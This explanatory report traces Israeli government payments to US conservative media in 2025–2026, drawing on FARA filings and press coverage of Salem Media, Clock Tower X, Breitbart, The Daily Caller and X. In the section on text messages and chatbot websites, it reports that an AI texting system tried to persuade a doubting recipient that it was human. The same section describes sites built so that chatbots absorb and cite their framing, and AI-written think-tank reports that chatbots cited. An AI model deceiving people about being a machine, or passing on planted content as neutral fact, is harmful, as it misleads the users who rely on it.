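# Israeli government spending on conservative American media, 2025–2026

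## What was reported and how the money reached American media

In 2025 and 2026 the Israeli government hired a series of American firms to repair its standing with the US public, and some of the money went on to conservative media companies. The arrangement drew wide attention on 18 July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published *Israel’s $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion*. Severns, Dawsey and Andrews (2026) described an effort costing tens of millions of dollars that relied on artificial intelligence and on "directly paying conservative media". They noted that about 60% of American adults now have an unfavourable view of Israel.

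The Journal referred to "conservative media" but named only one conservative outlet, Salem Media, a Christian media company whose hosts include Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump. Salem's chief strategy officer is Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Parscale also leads Clock Tower X, the firm with Israel's largest active US influence contract in mid-2026. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, Salem and Parscale told the Journal that the money had paid for more than $500,000 of online advertising, and that they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel. Other filings and other reporters identified Breitbart, The Daily Caller, Senator Ted Cruz's podcast and the Christian broadcasters.

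Most of the Journal article dealt with the wider campaign. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Israel had hired at least six firms in a year, and at least three dozen people, many of them from marketing, had newly registered as its agents. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, told the Journal that Israel was on course to outspend every other country on influence work disclosed to the US government. The institute, which argues for a more restrained US foreign policy, did much of the early research on these contracts through its staff and its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, mostly using public federal filings.

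In the same week, Time magazine published its own investigation. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) summarised its finding that Parscale had built a network of paid influencers to shore up support for Israel. Parscale told the Journal that he had hired no influencers for Israel. Vice President JD Vance then accused some Israeli officials of manipulating American opinion to keep the war with Iran going. Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign undermining* carried a statement in which Parscale denied attacking the peace deal or the administration. Israel's allies told the Journal that the country needs such a campaign to answer those of Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement.

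### The route of a payment

The payments that reporters have traced were indirect. The money for Salem passed through several intermediaries, and the other purchases followed much the same route.

The money starts with Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whose chief of staff, Eran Shayovich, is the contact for Clock Tower X, an American contractor. The ministry works through LAPAM, the Israeli Government Advertising Agency, which produces and buys advertising for Israeli ministries. LAPAM uses Havas Media, a French-owned advertising group that hires American contractors, as Responsible Statecraft reported when it revealed the first Clock Tower X contract in 2025. Havas's German company handles this business. The work order that Clock Tower X (2026) filed with the US Justice Department is on the letterhead of Havas Media Germany, in Frankfurt, and is addressed to Clock Tower X in Medina,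 Ohio. Clock Tower X then pays subcontractors and suppliers, including Salem Media Representatives, a subsidiary of Salem Media.

A Havas employee told the Quincy Institute that Israel needed a middleman with a large network of creative agencies and media contacts. *The Eighth Front*, the institute's paper on Israeli influence spending, counts seven American firms that Havas has subcontracted under the foreign-agent law since 2024. Havas's earlier work for Israel mainly promoted tourism.

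An outlet at the end of the payment chain may not know whose money it is taking. The Daily Caller told Responsible Statecraft, for its article *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push*, that its records listed LAPAM as the buyer of one set of advertisements and that its sales representative did not know what LAPAM was. Salem cannot claim the same ignorance, because the contractor is also a Salem executive.

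Only a small share of the Clock Tower X money is known to have reached a media company. In a statement filed in May 2026, the firm reported receiving over $15 million through Havas. Responsible Statecraft's *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media*, an investigation co-published by The Intercept (2026), reports that the firm had passed $13 million of this to other businesses. About $6 million went to SparkFire, which runs AI text-message campaigns, and just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies, the firm of the Republican strategist Mike Shields. Three Tech, a software developer, received nearly $500,000. Salem received about $500,000, or roughly 3% of what Havas had sent. The media share could be higher, because Portman Road's work included advertising and "media placement", and it may have paid outlets that reporters have not yet identified.

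### The law behind the paper trail

Almost everything known about these payments comes from filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, or FARA. Under this law, people who work to influence Americans at the request or direction of a foreign government must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming an agent, and before they start work. They must submit each written contract, describe any oral one, and report the money they receive and spend. The law covers attempts to sway "any section of the public within the United States" on policy or on a foreign government's interests, so a publicity campaign counts even if nobody lobbies a politician. Whoever signs a filing swears to its contents under penalty of perjury, and the Justice Department puts the documents online. "Foreign agent" is a legal status and does not imply spying.

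For decades Israel had little need for registered foreign agents because organisations like the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) made its case in Washington. These organisations do not register, arguing that Americans fund them and that they take no orders from a foreign government. The Quincy Institute argues that the fall in public support after the Gaza war led the Israeli government to hire its own contractors, over whom it has more control. Those contractors have to register, so the public can read their invoices. The law's requirements for the outlets that take the money are less clear.

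### Advertisements and placements

Coverage of the campaign often conflates advertising purchases with media placements. An advertising purchase is a payment for space or airtime to carry the buyer's own message. A media placement, paid or unpaid, gets a message, guest or story into the outlet's own content. Targeted Communications, a Republican-aligned public affairs firm that Israel also hired through Havas, did both. It bought advertisements in Breitbart and The Daily Caller and pitched stories and guests to broadcasters, contacting Fox News 48 times.

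Readers can usually recognise an advertisement, but a placement looks like the outlet's own judgment. Clock Tower X's first contract called for "integration of narrative messaging" into Salem's properties. The American Conservative wrote that this wording suggested a subtler approach than the marked advertorials or sponsored content foreign governments typically use to reach American audiences.

Advertising agencies use "media placement" to mean space they have bought. The standard client terms of one American agency, Moroch (2024), define it as advertising, sponsorship or promotional media "purchased by Agency". The "media placement" for which Clock Tower X paid Portman Road may therefore have been only ordinary advertisements, and the phrase's appearance in a filing is not evidence that anyone paid for favourable journalism.

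### What the totals cover

The largest figure in the coverage, more than $700 million, is Israel's 2026 budget for public diplomacy worldwide. Ministers proposed 2.35 billion shekels, which writers convert to either $730 million or $750 million. The money is meant to pay for social media campaigns, work with civil society groups, and visits to Israel by politicians and influencers. In 2025 the ministry brought over 300 delegations from 70 countries. That year's allocation was 545 million shekels, about $150 million, on top of the ministry's existing funds. American conservative media account for a tiny part of this spending. The known Salem purchase is less than a tenth of one percent of the 2026 budget.

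The $50 million in the Journal's headline refers to American firms and makes more sense as the value of their contracts. The Jerusalem Post took it to mean that Israel had already paid them at least that much, but most of the sum comes from Clock Tower X's contract, and in mid-July three of that firm's monthly instalments, totalling $13.5 million, were not yet due. The full Clock Tower X contract and the $9.9 million that Targeted Communications received add up to more than $56 million, so $50 million is not an upper limit.

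Clock Tower X began with much less money. Shaw (2025), in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, reported that Parscale registered on 18 September 2025 for a contract worth $6 million. Havas would pay $1.5 million a month for four months, to the end of December, and Parscale's firm would add matching funds. In return, Clock Tower X promised at least 100 original pieces of content a month and 5,000 variants of them, with 80% tailored to the platforms Generation Z uses. It also promised 50 million paid impressions a month, at an average price below $2 per thousand. An impression is one display of an advertisement to one person, whether or not that person notices it. At that price, 50 million impressions would cost less than $100,000, a small part of the $1.5 million monthly fee.

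On 26 December 2025 the firm filed new terms worth $9 million, which reporters interpreted differently. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and Sludge (2026) both read them as an increase from $6 million to $9 million. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war* described a newer contract, with a $6 million lump sum and a $3 million advertising budget, that followed the original monthly payments. On that reading, the $9 million was in addition to the first $6 million.

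The later receipts favour the Examiner's version, because $6 million and $9 million add up to the $15 million that Clock Tower X reported in May. But in April 2026, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* put Israel's payments so far at $9 million and said Israel had recently renewed the contract. Axios may have been repeating the December contract figure. If it meant all the cash paid to date, Clock Tower X would have had to record about $6 million more within weeks.

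On 7 June 2026, Clock Tower X filed a Havas work order, dated 2 June, for seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October. The payments total $31.5 million, and the monthly rate is three times the original.

| Period | Terms | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | $1.5 million a month | $6 million | $6 million |
| Terms filed 26 December 2025 | $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising | $9 million | $15 million |
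| April to October 2026 | $4.5 million a month | $31.5 million | $46.5 million |

This sum matches the Quincy Institute's figure of $46.5 million and is consistent with the Journal's "more than $45 million", so the total was probably calculated this way. If the $15 million reported in May included the April instalment, however, the sum counts some money twice. The Quincy Institute also describes the total as one year's pay, although the instalments cover fourteen months. Coverage of Time's investigation in July still gave the figure of $1.5 million a month, which was long out of date by then.

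All seven lines of the work order are labeled "Digital Advertising", but that does not show that the $31.5 million would go to websites like Salem's. Clock Tower X described the arrangement on the accompanying form as a "Monthly fee for services", and the largest known recipient of the earlier money was a texting company. EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* points out that the schedule does not establish how much anyone spent.

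It is unknown whether Israel renewed the contract after October. A U.S. Department of Justice list of filings shows that Clock Tower X submitted material every few days up to 2 August 2026, well within the agreed contract period. On 2 November, EconoTimes still cited the April-to-October schedule and mentioned no extension. Israel was still hiring other firms, including Starboard, a Trump fundraising vendor with its own network of conservative news sites, which registered for a $500,000 campaign days before the November midterm elections (Shaw, 2026, *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*).

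### Text messages and websites for chatbots

The media purchases were part of a larger operation that mostly bypassed the press. Since November 2025, Americans have received text messages from groups called Friends for Peace and Partners in Peace, in which senders named Emma or Sarah ask for their views on Israel. SparkFire's software writes the messages, analyses the replies and uses them to target what it sends next, often with links to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. SparkFire says that human staff take part throughout. One recipient, the artist Beth Surdut, told the Journal that the sender kept rephrasing her words back to her and, when she said she doubted it was a person, tried to convince her that it was. Friends for Peace does not appear to exist as a nonprofit or a company, but its name is at the foot of a web page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed with the Justice Department,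 near a notice that the firm distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel.

That page belongs to FactSignal, one of at least 11 websites that Clock Tower X had set up by March 2026. The contract calls for sites that "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning pages that chatbots such as ChatGPT will absorb or cite when users ask about Israel. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a mock AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. It favoured well-sourced, tightly organised text in a factual tone. Parscale's team says popular chatbots now use the material but declined to give Axios any data. Reporters at Axios and the Washington Examiner tried their own prompts, and none of the answers cited the sites. A separate Israeli-funded project may have had more success. According to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m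 Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), Israel paid a firm called Piro to run a think tank that published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days, and Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have all cited the think tank.

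## Advertisements and a messaging clause at Salem Media

Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, spent Israeli money on advertising at Salem Media while Parscale was Salem's chief strategy officer. The firm's contract also promised to put Israel's messages into Salem's properties. There is good evidence for both the purchase and the promise, which critics often combine into the claim that Israel paid Salem for favourable coverage. But nobody has published proof that Salem's hosts or editors changed anything in return.

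### The company and its audience

Edward Atsinger III and Stuart Epperson launched Salem more than 50 years ago. Salem Media Group (2025) describes itself to investors as specialising in "Christian and conservative content". It owns the political websites Townhall, RedState and PJ Media, and Larry Elder is one of its talk hosts. The American Conservative's *FARA Filing Shows Plans to Promote Pro-Israel Messaging at Conservative Salem Media* reported in late 2025 that Salem had 82 radio stations. Salem's podcasts at the time included The Dinesh D'Souza Podcast, The Josh Hammer Show and The Charlie Kirk Show.

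The audience figures in that article come from Salem, which claimed 80 million website page views and 37 million app visits a month, 4 million newsletter subscribers and 44 million Facebook "fans". These numbers measure activity more than people. Salem also claimed to deliver 310 million newsletters a month, or about 77 per subscriber, so a fairly small group of devoted readers could account for a lot of the traffic.

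Salem's business was shrinking when it received Israel's money. According to Talkers' *Salem Media's 2025 Total Net Revenue Down 10.5%*, Salem took in $212.7 million in 2025 and lost $34.6 million. Its broadcast advertising revenue fell by 36% after it shut down its Christian music formats and sold many stations, while digital revenue grew by 5.5%. Salem Media Group's *Quarterly Report* (2026) shows that the company lost another $2.6 million in the first three months of 2026, and that it ended March with no cash on its balance sheet and was relying on a credit line.

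Clock Tower X's purchase, at a little over $500,000, equals about a quarter of one percent of Salem's annual revenue. A company of that size seems unlikely to give up control of its editorial line for that amount, although Salem has no cash and would welcome the money.

Salem also has business ties to the president's family. The Desk (2025) reported that the company was acquiring 30% of MxM News, a news app from a startup owned by Donald Trump Jr. Under a separate long-term agreement, Salem would keep distributing Lara Trump's podcast and she would take an equity stake. These ties may have made Salem more attractive to Israel than its audience size alone would have.

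### The promise and the purchase

In 2025, Clock Tower X agreed to deliver, among other things, "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels". Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* noted at the time that it was unclear what this would look like. The campaign's stated aim was to combat antisemitism, and Truthout pointed out that the contract revealed little about the messages.

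In marketing, "integration" could mean banner advertisements on Townhall, sponsored articles, or commercials that a host reads aloud. It could also cover guests and talking points. The phrase "aligned distribution channels" is even less specific.

The clause is good evidence of what Israel wanted and what Parscale offered. Unlike most contractors, Parscale held a job that might have allowed him to do what he promised. But the agreement was between Clock Tower X and Havas, and it did not oblige Salem's hosts to say anything. The clause also does not show that Parscale delivered what he promised.

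It is also unclear whether the promise still applies. Clock Tower X (2026) did not mention Salem in the paperwork for its new payment schedule, which it filed in June. The firm described its work as "strategic communications, planning, and media services" for the campaign against antisemitism. But the filing updated an existing agreement, so the Salem clause may still be in force.

The evidence for the purchase is a separate document, the supplemental statement that the U.S. Department of Justice lists under 18 May 2026. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* took the $500,000 figure from that statement. Salem and Parscale later gave the Journal the same figure, so nobody disputes that Israeli money reached Salem.

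It is harder to establish what the advertisements contained and where they ran. Clock Tower X files copies of the material it distributes, and many of them are public. In an e-mail of 22 April 2026, sent under the name "The Truth about Iran", Clock Tower X (2026) warned that there are consequences for anyone who messes with America. The e-mail came from allyvia.org, a site that Parscale's team built, so it was not a Salem newsletter. On 3 August, Clock Tower X (2026) also filed images with the slogan "Strong allies. Safer America." Both the e-mail and the images carry a notice that the firm distributes them on behalf of the State of Israel. The August filing does not identify where the images appeared, so they could have run on Townhall or on sites unrelated to Salem.

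At the 2025 contract's price ceiling of $2 per thousand impressions, $500,000 would buy 250 million impressions, enough to put one advertisement on every page view of Salem's websites for three months. Salem may well have charged more, especially for space in newsletters, in which case the money bought far fewer impressions.

The $500,000 includes only the payments in the May statement. Israel tripled Clock Tower X's monthly fee starting in April, so the firm may have bought more from Salem since.

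### Parscale's two jobs

According to Ynet, Parscale flew to Israel in late 2024, well before he had a contract, and told officials that companies he had built and invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" in the fight against misinformation and hatred of Jews. He returned regularly to brief them. He may not have had Salem in mind, but he was offering access to conservative audiences, and the contract that followed named Salem.

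When Parscale registered as Israel's agent in September 2025, he was already Salem's chief strategy officer, though Truthout described him as new. The law on foreign agents requires disclosure and does not forbid an agent to hold another job, but his two jobs can conflict. He should want the best outlets at the lowest price when he buys advertising for Israel, but as a Salem executive he should want Israel to spend its money at Salem and pay a high price. If a popular Salem host turned against Israel, Israel might want Salem to feature that host less, while Salem might want to feature the host more.

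Whether the conflict did any harm depends on who at Salem negotiated the sale, whether Parscale stayed out of it, and what other advertisers paid for the same space. In their replies to the Journal, at least as Ynet reports them, Salem and Parscale did not address any of these points.

Ashley Evdokimo, who works with Parscale at his digital strategy company, Campaign Nucleus, is in a similar position. According to The Intercept, citing her LinkedIn profile, she became Salem's vice president for communications in September 2025, the same month Israel hired Parscale. A month later she registered as a foreign agent for Israel and joined the Clock Tower X team. Her title at Salem means that a journalist who asks the company about its dealings with Israel may be questioning someone who works for Israel, though it does not suggest any authority over what hosts talk about.

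Clock Tower X also sent Israeli money to Eyesover, an AI company of Parscale's that shares its address in Medina, Ohio. Political consultants often steer a client's budget towards businesses they know or have an interest in. The Eyesover payment suggests that Parscale may have made the Salem purchase for this reason rather than to capture the network, in which case Israel would have as much reason to complain as Salem's listeners.

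### Salem's accounts and its new owner

Salem had outside stockholders until August 2026, so its financial reports are a possible source on the Israeli purchase. The income statement for the first quarter of 2026 gives revenue as a single total, which would include any sale to Clock Tower X. It also lists $553,000 for dealings with related parties, meaning people or businesses with close ties to the company. That figure is an expense Salem paid, not money it received from Clock Tower X. Salem had paid related parties a similar amount, $554,000, in the same quarter of 2025, months before Israel hired Parscale.

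The American Conservative found a reference to Israel in a Salem filing, which warned that "military conflict in Ukraine and Israel" could reduce advertisers' spending. The warning comes from a routine passage about the economy that also lists inflation, tariffs and interest rates. The magazine saw a tension between that risk and Salem's pro-Israel commentary, but this interpretation reads too much into the passage.

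In the letter that opens its May 2026 proxy statement, Salem Media Group (2026) asked stockholders to approve a sale to WaterStone, the operating name of a nonprofit called The Christian Community Foundation. The sale involved another conflict of interest, because WaterStone had the right to appoint two of Salem's directors, and one of them, WaterStone president Richard von Gnechten, chaired the board. Salem therefore set up a committee of disinterested directors to negotiate the terms and made the sale depend on approval by a separate majority of stockholders with no material tie to WaterStone.

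The letter does not mention Parscale, but a company would disclose an executive's outside contracts in the sections on related-party transactions, not in a letter about a merger. The Intercept's reporting does not cite any such disclosure.

WaterStone already had 49.5% of the votes through its preferred stock. It paid $1 for each common share, about 250% more than the market price before the announcement. The premium was much smaller relative to the price in August 2025, when the shares traded at 87 cents. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, had to approve the change of control. Its *Public Notice* (2026) dates the approval for a station near Sacramento to 8 July. The sale closed in August, and Salem Media Group announced it on the 20th in *Salem Media Completes Acquisition by WaterStone, Begins New Chapter as Private Company* (2026).

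Suspicion about the buyout centres on Tim Dunn, a Texas oil billionaire, evangelical preacher and major Trump donor. Dunn chairs the Christian Advisory Board of the Israel Allies Foundation, a pro-Israel organisation. He also leads the Hexagon Foundation, WaterStone's largest institutional donor, which gave it $70 million in 2025. Based on the share count Salem reported for March 2026, WaterStone needed about $32 million to buy the common stock. Hexagon's gift would have more than covered the purchase, but The Intercept did not show that WaterStone used it for that.

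Dunn and Parscale also founded the Florida chapter of a company called Jackson Parker in early 2025. The company shares an Ohio office with several Parscale companies that work on the Israel project. When Jackson Parker advertised for a director of strategic communications, it described its mission as fighting antisemitism and improving public understanding of Israel. The director would have to maintain compliance with FARA. The Intercept concluded that the company "appears to be involved" in Parscale's Israel contract.

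The timing makes it unlikely that the buyout grew out of that contract. In a May statement published in Barrett Media's *Salem Media Purchased By WaterStone* (2026), Atsinger said that Salem and WaterStone had met "some 24 months ago". That puts their first contact around the middle of 2024, before Parscale made his pitch in Israel and more than a year before Israel hired him. There is also no evidence of Israeli money in the purchase.

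Salem's owner relies on a donor, Dunn, who was committed to Israel anyway and was already in business with Parscale. People with those convictions would favour pro-Israel programmes whether or not a government paid for advertisements. Von Gnechten said the sale was "not about changing what Salem is", according to The Desk's *Salem Media completes sale to WaterStone, ending public company run* (2026).

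The sale will also make Salem harder to track. The company no longer has public stockholders to report to, so the filings of Israel's contractors are now the best public source on any further purchases from Salem.

### Whether Israel bought editorial content

In 2025, Salem did not respond to questions from The American Conservative about the arrangement. None of the people or companies in The Intercept's article responded to its questions in May 2026. In July, Salem and Parscale denied to the Journal that they pay hosts for specific statements about Israel. Salem's chief executive, David Santrella, added that the hosts had built their careers by speaking their minds, "not by reading someone else's script".

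This denial covers only payment for particular words. A host can help a client in other ways, for example by interviewing a guest the client suggested. The denial also leaves unclear whether or how the messaging clause was carried out. Parscale may have met that obligation just by buying online advertisements, and if so, he could settle much of the argument by presenting them.

The hosts' opinions count in Salem's favour. Many of them have long supported Israel, according to Ynet, and would hardly need payment to continue. In the autumn of 2025, D'Souza wrote on X that "anti-Israel pundits" were "NOT the base of MAGA, or of the GOP". Hammer compared Israel's conservative critics to a fox in a hen house in the Daily Mail and called for someone to neutralise it. Both men made these remarks after Parscale's contract had begun, so the remarks alone cannot show what they thought before. But an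 advertising purchase at the company that carries their podcasts seems an unlikely explanation for such fierce public positions.

Money could still have had a less visible effect, such as changing how often a host brings up Israel or leading a host with doubts about the war in Gaza to keep them private. Ynet adds that Salem's hosts at times echo one another's messages, which is equally consistent with shared talking points and with like-minded hosts following the same news. A researcher could test for an effect by comparing Salem's output before and after September 2025 with that of a similar network that took no Israeli money. Neither The Intercept nor The American Conservative attempted this.

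Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now a podcaster, objected to the arrangement itself. He asked how the country's second-largest conservative talk network could be "run by a registered foreign agent". That exaggerates Parscale's role, since he is one of Salem's executives and Santrella runs the company. But Bannon's objection applies regardless of what any host has said on the air. Salem's hosts know that a senior colleague is paid to improve Israel's image, and some may choose their words accordingly without being asked, a possibility that Salem's denial does not address.

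The evidence reporters have published so far does not connect Israel's money or agents to particular programmes or articles. Proving that Israel bought editorial content would require that connection.

| Kind of evidence | What it would establish | What is public about Salem |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Israel wanted its messages in Salem's properties | The 2025 messaging clause |
| Payments | Israeli money reached the company | Over $500,000, for advertising |
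| Advertisements with outlet and date | What Salem's audience saw | Labelled material, with no confirmed match to Salem |
| Host-read spots | Hosts voiced Israel's message as a commercial | None reported |
| Scripts or talking points | Israel's agents supplied hosts' words | None reported |
| Guest bookings | Israel's agents influenced who appeared | None reported |
| Instructions to hosts or editors | Executives shaped coverage for the client | None reported |

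The gaps in the lower half of the table are somewhat informative, because comparable evidence has come out elsewhere, such as Targeted Communications' approaches to Fox News. They are less informative at Salem than they would be at another company. An outside public relations firm has to contact a producer to pitch a guest, which leaves a record, but Parscale could raise the subject with a colleague in person. If anything of the kind happened, internal e-mails or a host's testimony would be more likely to reveal it than an invoice.

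### The claim about The Charlie Kirk Show

Max Blumenthal, the editor of The Grayzone, a website fiercely critical of Israel, makes a more serious allegation. He argues that Parscale, a registered Israeli agent, gained control of Charlie Kirk's show after Kirk, a conservative activist, was assassinated in September 2025. *Foreign Agent for Israel Gained Control Over Charlie Kirk's Show* (Kyrylenko, 2026) relayed his argument in The New American, a magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society.

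The allegation starts from real facts. Salem had distributed Kirk's show since 2020, and later carried it as a podcast while other hosts took over the radio slot. Parscale was a senior executive at Salem, and his work for Israel officially began on 18 September, eight days after Kirk's death. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Salem was already distributing the show before Kirk died and Parscale had been pitching to Israel since late 2024.

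The primary documents do not support the claim of control. The messaging clause refers to Salem's properties in general and names no programme. Clock Tower X's contract update of June 2026 mentions neither Salem nor Kirk. Distributing a show is also different from controlling it. A distributor delivers the programme to its audience and usually sells advertising around it. It has some leverage because it can threaten to drop the show, but the producers can still choose the presenters, guests and subjects. Proving Blumenthal's claim would require an agreement giving Salem or Parscale power over those choices, or an account from a staff member, and neither has come to light.

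Kirk had urged Israel to improve its publicity. In a letter to the Israeli government, quoted by Axios, he professed a "deep love for Israel" and warned that it was "losing the information war" and needed a "communications intervention". Israel then hired Parscale to provide something close to that. The letter does not show that Kirk would have welcomed Israeli advertising or messages on his own show.

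### The $5 million for Portman Road

Portman Road Strategies received nearly ten times as much Israeli money as Salem did, in return for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. The Intercept found in Virginia state records that Mike Shields runs the firm. He is a former chief of staff of the Republican National Committee and worked as a strategist for Kevin McCarthy, the former House speaker.

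Shields and Parscale have worked together for years. During Trump's first term they consistently recommended each other's services, and Parscale often persuaded Republican campaigns, including Ron DeSantis's in Florida, to hire Shields's other firm, Convergence Media. Convergence now supplies most of the labour for the Israel contract. The Intercept counted 14 Convergence employees among the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team. The copy of the April e-mail about Iran in the Justice Department's files also has Convergence's name on it, perhaps because a Convergence employee printed it.

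The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* says there are "scores" of Convergence subcontractors, which looks too high. But the Justice Department's list shows the team growing, with seven more people registering under Clock Tower X between 27 May and 31 July 2026.

Some of the $5 million may therefore have gone to wages and other running costs instead of media. The Intercept gives one total for all four kinds of work and does not name any station, website or podcast that received any of the money. Portman Road could have bought more space at Salem, advertised on other conservative outlets or social media, or spent most of the money on polls.

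Clock Tower X had passed on $13 million to other businesses by May. About $12 million of that went to SparkFire, Portman Road, Three Tech and Salem, and roughly $1 million went to everyone else. If Parscale's operation paid large sums to other conservative media companies in that period, most of the money must have gone through one of these four firms, most likely Portman Road. Portman Road's invoices would show which outlets it paid, if any, but nobody has published them.

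## Advertisements in Breitbart, The Daily Caller and on X

Portman Road's invoices are not public, but Israel's other large contractor in late 2025, Targeted Communications Global, has disclosed a dated list of its payments to media companies. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2026), which the Justice Department received on 30 June 2026, covers the six months to 31 March. It lists $1,976,014 to X Corp., which runs the social network X; $40,000 to Breitbart, the populist news site that Steve Bannon used to run; and $7,500 to The Daily Caller, a conservative site that Tucker Carlson co-founded.

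Havas sent the firm almost $9.9 million for Israel in that period. Breitbart and The Daily Caller together received about 0.5 percent of that money, and X received roughly forty times as much as the two sites combined.

### What the contract paid for

The contract that Targeted Communications Global (2026) filed on 2 July is a Havas letter dated 27 April 2026, four months after Havas made its last payment. It lists seven charges, all for work in 2025. The firm charged $1,545,000 a month for "Strategic and Creative Consulting" from September to December, and about $3.7 million for advertising from October to December. The charges match the firm's receipts to within a dollar, so the letter looks more like a bill written afterwards than an agreement for future work.

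Responsible Statecraft called the Targeted Communications contract one of the most lucrative active foreign lobbying contracts in the country. It may no longer be active, since the charges stop in December 2025. While the work lasted, Israel paid the firm nearly $2.5 million a month, well above what Clock Tower X was getting at the time.

By the end of March the firm had spent $3.6 million.

| Recipient | Dates of payment | Amount |
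|---|---|---|
| X Corp. | 9 January, 28 January and 11 March 2026 | $1,976,014 |
| Unnamed consulting firm | 29 October 2025 and 5 February 2026 | $750,000 |
| Film, casting and voice companies | October 2025 to January 2026 | about $618,000 |
| Unicepta, for media analysis | November 2025 to February 2026 | $160,150 |
| Breitbart | 12 November 2025 | $40,000 |
| The Daily Caller | 13 October 2025 | $7,500 |
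| Smaller suppliers | October 2025 to February 2026 | about $32,000 |

That leaves $6.3 million for the firm's own staff, its profit and any bills still to come. Even if all the production costs count as advertising, more than $1 million of the advertising charge had not gone to any outside supplier by the end of March. The firm may have kept that money as commission or paid for more advertisements later.

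### The two conservative sites

The Daily Caller says it did not know it was doing business with the Israeli government. Conor Coutts, its communications manager, told Responsible Statecraft that the site had no direct transaction with Israel or Havas. The site sold the advertising space in October 2025 to representatives of Targeted Communications. Its records listed the buyer as LAPAM, a name its sales representative did not recognise.

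This is plausible. LAPAM is a Hebrew acronym, and someone filling a $7,500 order has little reason to look it up. The money came from a company in Arlington, Virginia. Outlets routinely sell space to agencies whose clients they never meet, and they mainly need to know that the bill will be paid and that the advertisement meets their standards. A government can therefore buy space through intermediaries without anyone at the outlet deciding to do business with it.

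The buyer's name, Targeted Communications Global, was on the order. The firm's *Supplemental Statement* (2025) says it had registered on 29 August, six weeks before the sale, for a client it called "Government of Israel, Ministry of Tourism (LAPAM)". Anyone at The Daily Caller could have identified the client by looking the firm up in the public register.

The same search would be less helpful now because on 30 June 2026, Targeted Communications Global (2026) shortened the client's name to "LAPAM (through Havas Media Group USA LLC)", citing an inadvertent error in its first filing. The reference to the tourism ministry may well have been a mistake, but the correction also removed the words "Government of Israel".

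Neither The Daily Caller's account nor the firm's list of payments describes the advertisement. Someone at the site presumably saw it before it ran. An advertisement about Hamas or Iran would have been a clue to who was paying, but a picture of a beach in Tel Aviv might have looked like any other travel advertisement.

The site has since published several articles criticising Israel's influence campaigns, so the $7,500 it received evidently did not prevent such criticism. The articles are weak evidence of how the site would treat an advertiser it depended on, because the payment was small, the articles appeared months after the sale, and their editors may not have known about it.

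Breitbart does not appear to have commented on the $40,000 payment, so it is unclear whether its staff knew who the buyer was. Targeted Communications recorded one other contact with Breitbart, by phone on 16 September 2025, eight weeks before the payment, and gave its purpose as "PR Management". No other outlet appears in both the firm's contact logs and its list of advertising payments. The call may have gone to a journalist who knew nothing about the advertising, since newsrooms and sales departments usually work separately. It is a reason to ask Breitbart what the call was about, but it does not show that the advertising influenced any coverage.

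Together the two sites received less than a tenth of what Clock Tower X paid Salem.

### "Freedom Not Terror"

Targeted Communications' most visible product was a video campaign called "Freedom Not Terror", which posted clips on TikTok, Instagram, X, YouTube and Facebook from October to December 2025. The firm listed the campaign's accounts among the materials it had distributed for Israel.

The videos presented Israel as a country seeking peace, and its enemies as a threat to Americans and to Christians. One, "Religious Freedom", has more than 23 million views on YouTube. It claims that Iran has "built sleeper cells in the U.S." and features Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, who says that young people have learned to see stabbing a Christian in the heart as the most sacred thing they can do.

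The campaign's most viewed post on X is a 90-second video with 1.7 million views. Its narrator says that America, Israel and Arab nations have agreed on a peace plan, while Hamas and "radicalized Palestinians" want to continue their reign of terror. Responsible Statecraft pointed out that when the video appeared, Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor was accusing the Israeli army of breaking the Gaza ceasefire with daily bombardment, gunfire and the destruction of homes.

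Viewers could not easily tell who was behind the campaign. Eurovision News Spotlight's *'Freedom Not Terror'*, an analysis from the European Broadcasting Union's investigative network, found that some of the videos were on newly created accounts with no obvious government connection, and that the campaign relied on old footage.

According to the same analysis, Google's public database of advertisers showed that LAPAM itself was running the paid advertisements on Google's platforms, which include YouTube. Targeted Communications lists no payments to Google or to the owners of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The campaign received more than 224 million views on YouTube, and Israel seems to have bought that exposure directly, outside the $9.9 million contract. Eurovision News Spotlight had earlier reported a separate arrangement between Israel and Google, worth almost €40 million for six months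 of advertising. Targeted Communications' contract probably paid for making the videos, which would explain why the firm's list of payments includes casting and voice companies.

It is less clear what the $2 million paid to X bought. All three of the firm's payments date from 2026, after the "Freedom Not Terror" accounts had gone quiet. They could be late payments for the autumn, because Havas's letter also lists three monthly advertising charges. The view counts are harder to explain. Even at $10 per thousand impressions, five times Clock Tower X's price ceiling, $2 million would buy nearly 200 million impressions, but the campaign's most-viewed post on X had 1.7 million views. The public counter may leave out paid impressions. X also lets advertisers show posts that never appear on their profile, or the firm may have been promoting something else.

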